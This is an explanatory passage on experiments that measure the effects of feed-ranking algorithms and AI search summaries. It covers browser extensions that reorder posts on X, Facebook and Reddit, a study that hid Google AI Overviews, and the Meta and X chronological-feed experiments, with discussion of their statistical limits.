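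Two earlier projects did this with ads and search results. In 2023 Michelle Lam and colleagues presented Intervenr, which recorded the ads that 244 people saw for a week, then paired the participants at random and swapped their ads for a second week. People responded better to the ads targeted at them, but within days they began to get used to their partner's ads. Powermeter, which Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Moritz Hardt described in 2024, rearranged search results at random, for example by swapping the first two, to measure how much a search engine can steer clicks through order alone. Feeds are harder to alter than results pages because a program has to judge dozens of unfamiliar posts while the user waits.

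### From the server to the screen

Stray and colleagues did this on Facebook, X and Reddit for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. If Maria had been one of their volunteers, her visit to X would have gone like this:

1. As the page loads, the extension asks X for the first 50 or so posts.
2. It sends their text to the researchers' server, with any written description of a photo or video.
3. A program on the server scores the posts, then reorders them, removes some or adds others.
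4. The server returns the new list, and the page displays it as if X had sent it.

Facebook sends posts five at a time, so waiting for 50 would have left people looking at an empty page. The extension fetched ten first and another 35 in the background, so no post in the second group could move into the first.

In this invented example, a program scores each post separately for constructive and hostile language, then sorts the posts by the difference. It can't score the ad, so the ad stays in place.

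| Sent in position | Post | Constructive | Hostile | Difference | Displayed in position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insult aimed at a senator | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 5 |
| 2 | Advertisement | | | | 2 |
| 3 | Woman explains why she changed her mind | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | Argument about a school budget | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 5 | Thanks to flood volunteers | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3 |

If the program used only the constructive score, the argument about the budget would rank above the thank-you to the volunteers. Stray and colleagues tested both kinds of formula. Each moved posts by an average of about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

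Piccardi and colleagues explain in their guide to the method that moving a post down is easier than moving one up. An extension can hold back a hostile post and insert it 100 places later, when the reader gets there. But it can raise only posts the platform has sent, and if the platform selected them for engagement, few of them may be calm. Researchers who want more have to bring in posts from elsewhere, such as a list of accounts they monitor or other participants' feeds. An inserted post needs working like and share buttons, or people will notice that something is wrong.

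### Equal delay and a blinded control

Scoring takes time, and a slow page can itself change behaviour, because some people give up on it and others spend longer on the site while they wait. In Stray and colleagues' main comparison, the largest reported changes in daily use were between 12 and 22 seconds per site. If only the altered feeds had taken an extra second to load, someone who opened a site a dozen times a day would have spent about 12 more seconds waiting, and nobody could have separated that from the effect of the posts.

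The researchers therefore sent the control group's posts through the same server, which returned them in their original order. The server waited 500 milliseconds before answering anyone, and the scoring programs finished within that time in more than 95% of cases. The whole process took a second or two, mostly because the extension had to fetch the posts first. To keep a sudden slowdown from driving people away, the researchers increased the delay gradually during each person's first two weeks, before they altered any feed.

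Equal delay makes the groups comparable, but both then use a slower site than the real one. If slowness makes people scroll less, everyone in the study sees fewer posts than usual, and a change in ranking has less chance to affect them.

The control group also needs the extension, and participants shouldn't know which group they are in. Someone who knows researchers are hiding angry posts from her may report feeling calmer because she thinks she should. Blinding is easier when the extension only reorders posts, since few people know what order to expect, and harder when it inserts posts from accounts participants have never followed.

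### Hostile political posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues used the method on X for ten days before the 2024 presidential election, with 1,256 participants. A classifier picked out the political posts, and a GPT model scored them for anti-democratic content using definitions from social science research. Depending on the group, the extension moved the high-scoring posts down, moved them up or left the feed unchanged.

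People who saw fewer of these posts reported less affective polarization than the control group, a difference of 2.1 degrees on a feeling thermometer that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They also temporarily reported less anger and sadness. People who saw more of the posts reported more polarization and more negative emotions.

The result is more convincing because the two altered groups moved in opposite directions. If any change to the feed had made people friendlier, or if participants had guessed that the study was about friendliness, both groups should have moved the same way. But ten days is too short to show whether the effect lasts, and the study covered only one platform and one kind of post.

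### Three platforms for six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five rankings on 9,386 American adults between September 2024 and February 2025. Three came from a competition judged by a panel of academics, and the researchers chose the other two. The control group was about twice the size of each of the other groups. All participants answered a survey when they joined and were invited to two more, one in the week before the election and one in the week before the inauguration.

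The table gives each ranking's effect compared with the control group. Polarization and reported experience are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. An asterisk marks results that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if the ranking had no effect.

| What the ranking did | Polarization | Reported experience | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X |
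|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Also moved hostile posts down | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that challenge party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Replaced political posts with ones that a model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
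| Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | | |

The average effect on polarization was small. A shift of 0.027 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to roughly the 49th. Half of the index came from thermometer questions, where the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so a 1.5-degree drop would undo two and a half years of growth.

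That comparison makes the estimate sound more certain than it is. The 1.5 degrees alone has a margin of error running from no change to a narrowing of three degrees. The polarization index does pass the usual 5% test, but the researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed. The polarization result fails the strictest common correction for ten tests, which requires a result that chance would produce less than 0.5% of the time, compared with about 2% here.

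The index of reported experience is based on questions about whether people had recently learned something useful or made a meaningful connection on each site, and whether they had seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. The fall in this index passes the test, so the evidence that the new feeds made people's experience worse is stronger than the evidence that they made people less polarized. However, all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction as the earlier experiment on X, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the polarization result.

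The two rankings that most worsened participants' reported experience both added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. One of them also removed posts, some of which people may have valued. The ranking that added news was meant to improve participants' knowledge of current events but did not. Across all five rankings, the researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

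Stray and colleagues report that the five rankings together cut use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.2, and raised use of X by 0.32. But their supplementary tables give the same figures for the two rankings that only reordered posts, so the published figures probably describe only those two rankings. A simple average across all five gives 0.29 fewer minutes on Facebook, 0.12 fewer on Reddit and 0.13 more on X, so the rise on X is smaller than the paper's summary suggests.

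Averages also hide opposite effects on X, where one ranking cut use by half a minute a day and another raised it by nearly as much. People spent only about three minutes a day on X in the recorded browser, so both changes are about a sixth of their use. The increase shows that X's own ranking didn't produce the most desktop use possible, but not that less polarizing feeds in general keep people on the site.

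### Hiding AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested a much simpler change in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*. Their extension removed the AI Overview from Google's results page as it loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. They randomly assigned 1,065 Americans to keep the normal page (396 people), see it without the Overview (374) or have every search sent to AI Mode, Google's chat-style search (295). They had registered a plan for about 1,500 participants.

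Instead of adding a delay, the researchers checked that pages loaded about equally fast, in 2.02 seconds with Overviews hidden and 1.97 seconds when they weren't, according to PPC Land. Participants had to let the extension run in private windows, which most browser studies don't cover. The researchers also dropped 19 people who rated search results for Google, because their searches were part of their job. In the final survey, over 95% of each group either hadn't noticed a change or weren't sure.

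*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) first appeared in April 2026 and was revised in June. The revision covers 68,089 searches, about 41% of which triggered an Overview. For those searches, people clicked through to outside sites 0.37 times per search when they could see the Overview and 0.62 times when they couldn't. The paper puts the reduction at 39.8% and reports no change in clicks on ads. With the Overview, 73% of these searches ended without a click to an outside site, compared with 54% without it.

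After two weeks the researchers swapped the two groups. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that people who now saw Overviews clicked less and people who had lost them clicked more. This is useful support because it compares each person with herself. But the researchers had already paid the participants, and only about 60% kept the extension, so the second period covers a more willing group.

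Nearly all of the effect came from searches with the Overview at the top of the page, where it appeared more than 80% of the time. For those searches, clicks rose from 0.32 to 0.60 when the extension hid it. When the Overview sat lower, hiding it made almost no difference (0.68 and 0.69). That doesn't prove that moving Overviews down would restore the clicks, because Google decides where they go and may put them lower for searches where people want a website anyway. The effect was also concentrated in searches for information. There was no detectable effect for searches aimed at reaching a particular site or buying something, but these were less common and rarely triggered an Overview.

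Google has said that Overviews mostly remove visits in which people would have left the site immediately. Agarwal and Sen tested this by comparing clicks in the two groups. In both groups, about 40% of same-tab clicks led back to the results page, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds. Time on the site didn't differ measurably either.

This counts against Google's explanation, but the test is less sensitive than it looks. Only about 0.25 of the 0.62 clicks per search in the group without Overviews, or 40%, are extra. If short visits were five percentage points more common among the extra clicks than among the rest, the group's overall share of short visits would be only two points higher, a difference that a study of this size could easily miss.

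Both groups were equally satisfied with Google, at about 4 out of 5, and gave the same ratings for the quality of information and the ease of finding it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal told Seufert that people answered after two weeks and may have forgotten small gains in convenience. The survey could detect a large change, since ratings of satisfaction and quality were more than a point lower in the AI Mode group. The survey is therefore good evidence that people don't much miss Overviews when they disappear, but weak evidence that Overviews save them no time.

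### A naive estimate beside a randomised one

The April version of the paper reports clicks to outside sites for all four combinations of group and search. These figures can be used to directly test what a researcher would have concluded without an experiment.

| Clicks to outside sites per search | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced no Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

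Someone who only watched people use the normal page would have the first column. Searches with an Overview drew 0.25 fewer clicks than searches without one, a fall of 40%. The experiment compares the two figures in the top row and gives 0.23, a fall of 38%. In the terms used earlier for the selection problem:

naive difference = effect of the Overview + selection term

0.25 = 0.23 + 0.02

The selection term is small here, because searches that trigger an Overview would have drawn nearly as many clicks as other searches if the Overview had been hidden. If people had mostly received Overviews for questions that a sentence can answer, the top right figure would have been far below 0.63, and the naive estimate would have counted clicks that nobody was going to make as lost to the Overview. The selection term is larger for the share of searches with at least one click. That share was 28% with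 an Overview and 50% without one, but hiding the Overview raised it only to 46%, so selection accounts for 4 of the 22 points between them. A researcher with only the first column could not have known that either bias was this small.

The Pew Research Center's figures, first published in July 2025, are naive estimates. Besides the gap in clicks (8% of visits with an Overview, 15% without), Chapekis and colleagues found that people ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to other results pages. They used a statistical model to allow for differences between people and for three features of the search: its length, whether it was phrased as a question, and whether it contained both a noun and a verb. For very short searches that were not phrased as questions and did not contain both a noun and a verb, an Overview was still associated with roughly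 half the odds of a click. But searches that match on all three features can have different purposes, so the researchers rightly make no causal claim. According to PPC Land, Google called the study's method flawed and its set of searches skewed.

Pew's click rates are less than a third of the experiment's, at least partly because Pew counted a click only if the next page visited appeared on the first page of results that its researchers collected in April. The experiment also screened its participants for active desktop browsing. The studies are much closer in relative terms, with click rates on searches with an Overview 47% lower in Pew's data and 44% lower in the experiment's control group.

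In both studies, few people appear to click the links inside the Overviews. Pew found clicks on these links in 1% of visits and clicks on ordinary results in 8%, so the Overview links received about one click in nine. Agarwal and Sen found that cited links received about 8% of all clicks, which is closer to Pew's result than the 1% figure suggests.

### Placebo searches

The bottom row of the table is a check on the experiment. When Google produces no Overview, the extension has nothing to hide, so both groups see the same page. Agarwal and Sen treat these as placebo searches. If the extension had slowed people's browsers, or if people in the second group happened to be more inclined to click, clicks should differ in these searches too. They were 0.63 and 0.66, a difference that chance could easily explain.

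Google still sends Overviews to the group that doesn't see them, and the extension records each one before removing it, which lets it identify the searches that triggered an Overview in both groups. The share of searches that did so was almost the same, 43% in the control group and 41% in the other, so hiding Overviews doesn't seem to have changed what people searched for.

It is less certain whether removing the Overviews changed how often people searched. People who lost them made about five fewer searches over two weeks than the control group's 98, a difference the researchers describe as negligible. The margin of error runs from 22 fewer searches to 12 more, so Overviews could lead people to search noticeably more, offsetting some of the lost clicks, or somewhat less. Across all searches, with and without Overviews, the April figures are 0.52 clicks per search in the control group and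 0.64 in the group without Overviews. Overviews thus reduced clicks to outside sites from these people's searches by about a fifth, half the headline figure, because most searches had no Overview.

### Why the AI Mode results are only exploratory

People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group. Many people disliked the change and left. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a second one that restores a plain page of links by adding a code to each search. Agarwal and Sen counted both as leaving the study.

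This kind of loss can lower the average number of clicks even if AI Mode changes nobody's habits. Suppose 50 of 100 people like to open links and make 0.8 clicks per search, while the other 50 make 0.2, for an average of 0.5. If 30 of the people who like links leave the study because AI Mode shows too few of them, the average among the remaining 70 is (20 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2) ÷ 70 = 0.37, about as low as the figure the researchers found.

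The researchers also counted each AI Mode conversation as one search, even if it contained several questions, which has the opposite effect of raising the clicks per search. The combined effect of the two errors is unknown. The ratings are easier to interpret. The people who hated AI Mode most were probably the most likely to leave, so satisfaction probably dropped more than the researchers measured.

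### A change to the ranking, not the ranking itself

Suppose X has 1,500 posts it could show Maria, selects 50, and the researchers' extension re-sorts those 50. In the earlier notation, a is X's ranking, and a′ is X's ranking followed by the extension's sorting. The experiment estimates the difference between them, but it can't show what Maria would have seen if X had chosen a different 50.

A reduction in polarization therefore shows that X could make its users slightly less polarized by reordering what it already sends. It doesn't show that X's ranking made them polarized in the first place, since a newest-first feed might have done the same or worse. Similarly, finding no effect wouldn't show that ranking doesn't matter, because if a platform had already discarded every calm post, no reordering could produce a calm feed. Studies that switch the platform's own algorithm off, as Gauthier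 and colleagues did on X, instead compare feeds with and without that algorithm.

The recommender also keeps learning during the experiment. If the extension puts a gardening post first and Maria reads it, X may send more gardening posts the next day. After six months, her feed reflects both the researchers' sorting and X's response to her behavior. This is realistic, since a platform that adopted the new ranking would learn in the same way, but researchers can't attribute the whole effect to the sorting.

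Hiding an AI Overview comes closer to switching a feature off, because the rest of the page stays the same. But if Google dropped Overviews, it might fill the space with an extract from one website, as it did for years, and that would also answer some questions without a click. The 39.8% loss is measured against today's page without the Overview, so the loss compared with an older design could be smaller.

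### How much the phone dilutes the effect

An extension changes only what people see in one browser. Their attitudes belong to the whole person, who also scrolls on a phone. If a share s of somebody's feed passes through the extension, a simple correction is

effect of changing the whole feed = measured effect ÷ s

| Share of the feed that the extension changed | Implied narrowing of the party gap |
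|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 degrees |
| 50% | 3 degrees |
| 30% | 5 degrees |
| 9.5% | 16 degrees |

Stray and colleagues accepted only people who said they did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. If those reports are right, the correction could give at most 5 degrees. The last row uses the recorded data instead. Participants spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites in the recorded browser, and about half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. For someone who spends 90 minutes a day, the recorded time would be 9.5% of the total.

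The last row is hard to believe. Stray and colleagues cite a review of projects designed to reduce partisan hostility, where the average effect was 5.4 degrees. Reordering posts is unlikely to have three times that effect. Part of the problem is that the 90 minutes is people's own estimate of their time on all the sites they use.

The correction also depends on the strong assumption that each changed post has the same effect, however many others have changed and whichever device it appears on. Changing the whole feed could add less than the table implies if the first few calmer posts have the most effect, or more if people notice a change in tone only when they see it everywhere. The true effect of changing the whole feed is probably above 1.5 degrees, but desktop data cannot show how far above.

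The schedule caused further dilution. Three of the rankings began on X and Reddit in early October but on Facebook only on 21 October, about a week before the second survey opened. When the last survey opened on 10 January, 5,294 of the 9,386 participants still had the extension. Participants who answered that survey after removing the extension were back on the old feed but still counted as having the new one.

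Dilution doesn't affect every outcome. Agarwal and Sen changed a page and counted clicks on that same page, so what people did on their phones doesn't affect the 39.8%. The figure may not apply to phones, though. A phone may hide an Overview's sources until the user taps to see more, and the Overview takes up more of a small screen, so its effect there could well be larger.

Changes in time spent have the opposite problem. If people disliked the reordered Facebook and read it on their phones instead, the extension would record a fall in use even though their total time on Facebook had not changed.

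### No response from authors or friends

The participants' friends and the people who wrote the posts behaved as usual, because none of them knew about the new ranking and almost none of their readers had it. If a platform adopted it for everyone, people who write posts would learn which ones it ranks higher. Stray and colleagues expect this to make the effect larger, because journalists and politicians would adopt a more constructive tone and friends would share calmer posts.

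People who post could also learn to satisfy the classifier without becoming more constructive. For example, the researchers had planned to reward posts for nuance but dropped that measure because it mostly picked out long comments. On a platform that used it, people would have had a reason to write longer posts. An experiment on scattered volunteers can't show which response would be more common. As Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge, finding out would require changing the feeds of whole groups of connected people, which an extension can't do.

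The same limit applies to AI Overviews. The experiment measured people's clicks on pages that publishers had already written. If publishers lose a fifth of their visitors from Google, some may write less or block Google from using their work, and the results page would get worse even for people who never see an Overview.

### Open platforms

Bluesky removes some of these restrictions because it lets anyone run a feed. When a user opens a feed she has added to her account, the Bluesky app requests a list of posts from the feed operator's server. Researchers who run a feed can therefore choose from nearly everything posted publicly on the network, instead of the few dozen posts that a platform's algorithm has already picked. One example is Skygest, a feed of academic papers.

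The feed also works on phones, so an experiment doesn't need an extension, and nobody has to keep a browser running for six months. The server can randomly assign accounts to different rankings, and the delay is easy to keep equal because all the rankings come from the same server.

Operators can also randomise by author, which an extension can't usefully do. They could move posts by a random half of newcomers up the list and check whether those people post more than the other half in the following month. That would measure part of the response that browser experiments miss, provided enough of the newcomers' readers come from the feed for the newcomers to notice the change.

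A feed's operator sees what the app requested and which posts people liked, and Bluesky's protocol also lets the app report which posts a person has seen. But people choose which feeds to add, so a study of a feed that promotes calm political posts would mostly reach people who wanted them. Participants can also return to Bluesky's other feeds at any time, which dilutes the treatment much as phone use does in a browser study.

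An experiment on Bluesky also can't show what X's or TikTok's ranking does, because it doesn't use either company's software. It is better suited to comparing rankings that researchers design themselves, such as two ways of choosing news, to find out which one people keep using and what they read as a result.

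## Why turning an algorithm on and turning it off can give different results

A platform can stop ranking a person's feed and show the newest posts first, which a browser extension cannot do. Meta did this for thousands of volunteers around the 2020 American election, and their political attitudes did not detectably change. Three years later, Gauthier and colleagues ran a similar experiment on X. People who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one didn't change their views either, but people who moved the other way became more conservative on several issues. One might instead expect turning the algorithm off to reverse the effect of turning it on.

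### Switching the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the Meta experiment. It covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), published by Princeton SPIA, where Guess works. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen part of each group had a chronological feed while the rest kept the algorithmic one.

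Meta could reject the academics' proposals only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they published. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), Michael Wagner, who observed the project as its rapporteur, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta's influence over the agenda had made the researchers less independent.

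On Facebook, the chronological feed increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and reduced the share of uncivil content by almost half. People also spent 21% less time there, as Eckles (2023) notes in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

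Two parallel experiments on Facebook also did not change polarization. One removed reshared posts, which lowered people's knowledge of the news, and the other cut content from like-minded sources by about a third.

"No significant change" means any effect was too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. Cunningham (2023) puts the margin of error for affective polarization at about 0.03 standard deviations in each of the three experiments. American affective polarization rose by 1.1 standard deviations in about 40 years, so the experiments could have missed an effect as large as the average yearly increase. They also measured polarization only about six weeks after the feeds changed.

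Cunningham roughly guesses that social media's total effect on the country could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment measures, because these experiments changed part of each participant's feed for a short time and left their friends' feeds alone. An undetected effect of 0.03 would then correspond to a national effect of 0.3 to 0.6. He still doubts that social media caused most of the growth, since polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed.

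Whether an effect is significant can also depend on how researchers average the results. Eckles points out that among the participants themselves, the chronological feed lowered news knowledge by 0.035 standard deviations, with a range of 0.008 to 0.061. For the main results, the researchers weighted participants to resemble all American users. This made the estimates less precise, and the effect on knowledge was not significant.

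### Meta's emergency changes

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues published the letter *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* in *Science* in September 2024. They pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, many of them meant to limit false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, so readers could easily have mistaken the control group's algorithmic feed for Facebook's normal one.

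Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. The experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the study, the normal algorithm would have shown about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76).

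By that estimate, the emergency changes account for nearly half of the difference but don't reverse it. The calculation is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the fall in views began more than a month into the experiment. A surge in false claims after the election could also have hidden part of the changes' effect.

The public knows little about most of the 63 changes. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One of the 12 measures demoted posts containing keywords linked to claims of voter fraud, and Meta withdrew it on 30 November. In early December, Meta withdrew others that demoted probable hate speech and incitement. The baseline feed therefore changed more than once during the three months.

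Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stand by their process and results, and say they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their article did warn that a different ranking system might have given different results. That warning is a fair answer to anyone who applies the findings to another platform, but a weaker one to Bagchi and colleagues, because readers could not have known that the ranking had changed during the study. The dispute is mostly about what people saw. The finding on attitudes still holds, but it comes from comparing a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily made more cautious.

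### Switching the ranking on and off on X

When Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". The researchers could therefore pay people to use one or the other without X's help. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for seven weeks, with an equal chance of either.

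The result is two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who had to turn the algorithm on with those who kept the chronological feed. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who had to turn the algorithm off with those who kept it on.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers on the political questions mean a more conservative or pro-Kremlin answer, and an asterisk marks results that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

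| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| All questions on policy and current news | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |

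A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Of the people who switched the algorithm on, 25% called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. These effects are modest and have wide margins of error, and the overall effect could be as low as 0.04 or as high as 0.21 standard deviations.

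Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect, and a lack of participants can't explain this, since that comparison had three times as many people as the one for switching it on. Its margin of error, estimated from the P value, is about 0.04, which rules out a shift of 0.12 back towards liberal positions. If the two effects were equal and opposite, they would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14, with a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the asymmetry is probably real.

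### The extension as a measuring instrument

In this experiment the browser extension changed nothing. Because it saved posts from both tabs for the same person, it captured something that browser data normally lack, the feed this person would have had under another ranking. (It couldn't show how far they would have scrolled in each.)

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
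| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

X's algorithm promoted conservative posts relative to the chronological feed, but liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds. The sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The largest change was in posts from news organisations, which fell by more than half. The algorithm also showed posts that were more popular, averaging 13,212 likes compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

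The extra conservative posts don't fully explain the change in opinions. The conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, but their views hardly moved. It rose only from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents, who appear to account for most of the shift. They may have been more receptive, or the change from news reports to activists' posts may have mattered more than the balance between left and right. The researchers warn that the sample is too small to compare these groups reliably.

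The extension recorded 89% of people using their assigned feed, but only at one moment and in a desktop browser. Over the seven weeks, they probably also scrolled a lot on their phones.

These measurements date from 2023, about a year before Elon Musk endorsed Trump, and X can change its algorithm at any time. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports newer research in which the algorithm favoured posts that contradict users' stated values, especially for left-leaning users. The suggested reason is that people argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm counts their replies as interest. This fits the rise in conservative posts in Democrats' feeds in 2023.

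It also supports a point that Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, made in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He said that an algorithm that maximises engagement could favour conservative posts in one country and left-wing ones in another, depending on what people there react to.

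### Following accounts the algorithm suggested

PsyPost (2026) reports that the researchers suspected earlier studies had found no effect because first exposure to an algorithm has a permanent one. They propose that the effect lasts partly because people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. For example, a person might see an activist's posts in the algorithmic feed and follow the activist. After switching to the chronological feed, she would still see the activist's posts, because that feed shows everyone she follows.

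To test this, Gauthier and colleagues recorded which accounts participants followed at the end of the study. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. The increase in activist accounts came entirely from conservative activists. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off made no difference (about 10% in both groups).

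Just under half of the participants, 2,387 people, shared their account names, and the researchers did not pay them to do so. Of these, 556 had started on the chronological feed, so the gap of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. The researchers collected the lists of followed accounts only once, so they can't tell when anyone followed an account or which post prompted it.

The extension provides a second piece of evidence because, at the end of the study, it recorded the chronological tab even for people who had been using the algorithmic one. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, conservative accounts' share of posts in that tab was 9.0 percentage points higher for those who spent the seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who didn't. There was no such difference before the experiment. Since the chronological tab doesn't rank posts, the difference must have come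 mainly from whom people followed. But only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, this result is based on about 150 people.

Some evidence suggests that people rarely change which accounts they follow. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a field experiment in which prompting people who followed sources of misinformation did not change whom they followed. However, the prompt could have failed for other reasons, such as being too weak.

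### Other explanations for the asymmetry

The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, because X's default was the algorithmic one. They were slightly older, more often college graduates and more likely to use X for hard news. When Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such traits, the asymmetry remained. But they concede that they couldn't measure every difference between the groups. People who reject a default may like to be in control, and may also react differently when a study overrides their choice.

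That choice also casts doubt on the idea that the experiment measured a first exposure. Many of these people had probably used the default feed before they turned it off, so any permanent effect of the algorithm should already have occurred. The experiment may therefore have measured the effect of returning to the algorithm, or of using a version that had changed since they left it.

Opinions could also last regardless of which accounts a person follows. Someone who has come to distrust the Trump investigations may go on distrusting them after the posts stop. The study can't separate this from the effect of following new accounts, because nobody in it switched the algorithm on and then off again. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that nobody knows whether the effect persists, grows or fades over a longer period.

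Gauthier and colleagues look for support in studies where people left a platform entirely, since deactivating an account also stops a person from seeing posts by the accounts they follow. In Meta's 2020 project, researchers randomly chose some of 19,857 Facebook and 15,585 Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election. Leaving Facebook reduced reported net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

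In an earlier experiment, leaving Facebook for a month in 2018 reduced a broader index of political polarization. Cunningham objects that much of the reduction came from one question, about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer significant. Neither of the study's two measures of affective polarization changed significantly. The deactivation studies are therefore compatible with the proposed mechanism but provide little evidence for it.

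### When a present choice is a past effect

In an invented example, Daniel has used an algorithmic feed for eight years and follows 100 accounts that post equally often. He found 80 of them himself, including five about politics. The other 20 are all political, and he follows them only because the algorithm kept showing him their posts.

| Daniel's feed | Political share |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic, as now | 30% |
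| Chronological, from the 100 accounts he follows now | 25% |
| Chronological, from the 80 he would have followed anyway | 6% |

An experiment that switches off Daniel's algorithm lowers the political share of his feed by five percentage points. The algorithm's full effect, including the accounts it led him to follow, is 24 points. Nobody can observe the feed he would have had if he had never used the algorithm, because the platform has no record of which accounts he would have followed without it.

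Any study that treats his list of accounts as his own choice has the same problem. A study like the one Bakshy and colleagues carried out at Facebook would count his 20 extra accounts towards potential exposure, so the ranking would appear to have added little. Chen and colleagues also couldn't tell, in their study of YouTube, whether an earlier recommendation had led a subscriber to a channel. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* simulates a chronological feed in which users see only politicians and outlets they had already retweeted, so the simulation keeps any relationships that the real algorithm helped to create.

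The problem is probably worst for heavy users, who have had the most time to build up such lists. In Meta's experiment on reshares, the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American monthly user, according to Iyer. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the academic team on the Meta studies, told Marketplace that two years without the algorithm might have given a different answer from three months. If Daniel gradually unfollowed accounts that no longer interested him, the longer study would measure more of the 24 points.

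Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes which posts are available to everyone. Someone who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who learned to write for the algorithm. Participants in the Meta experiment also saw posts that friends had found in their own algorithmic feeds and shared. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* notes that the Meta design couldn't measure such effects.

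The Meta result is still good evidence of what happens when existing users switch to a chronological feed, which a government would want to know before requiring platforms to offer one. In 2020, users who were switched used the platform less and saw different posts, with no detectable change in their politics after a few weeks. The result is weak evidence on whether years of algorithmic ranking had already changed their politics. Switching the algorithm off could leave users' politics the same either because its earlier effects lasted or because it never had any.

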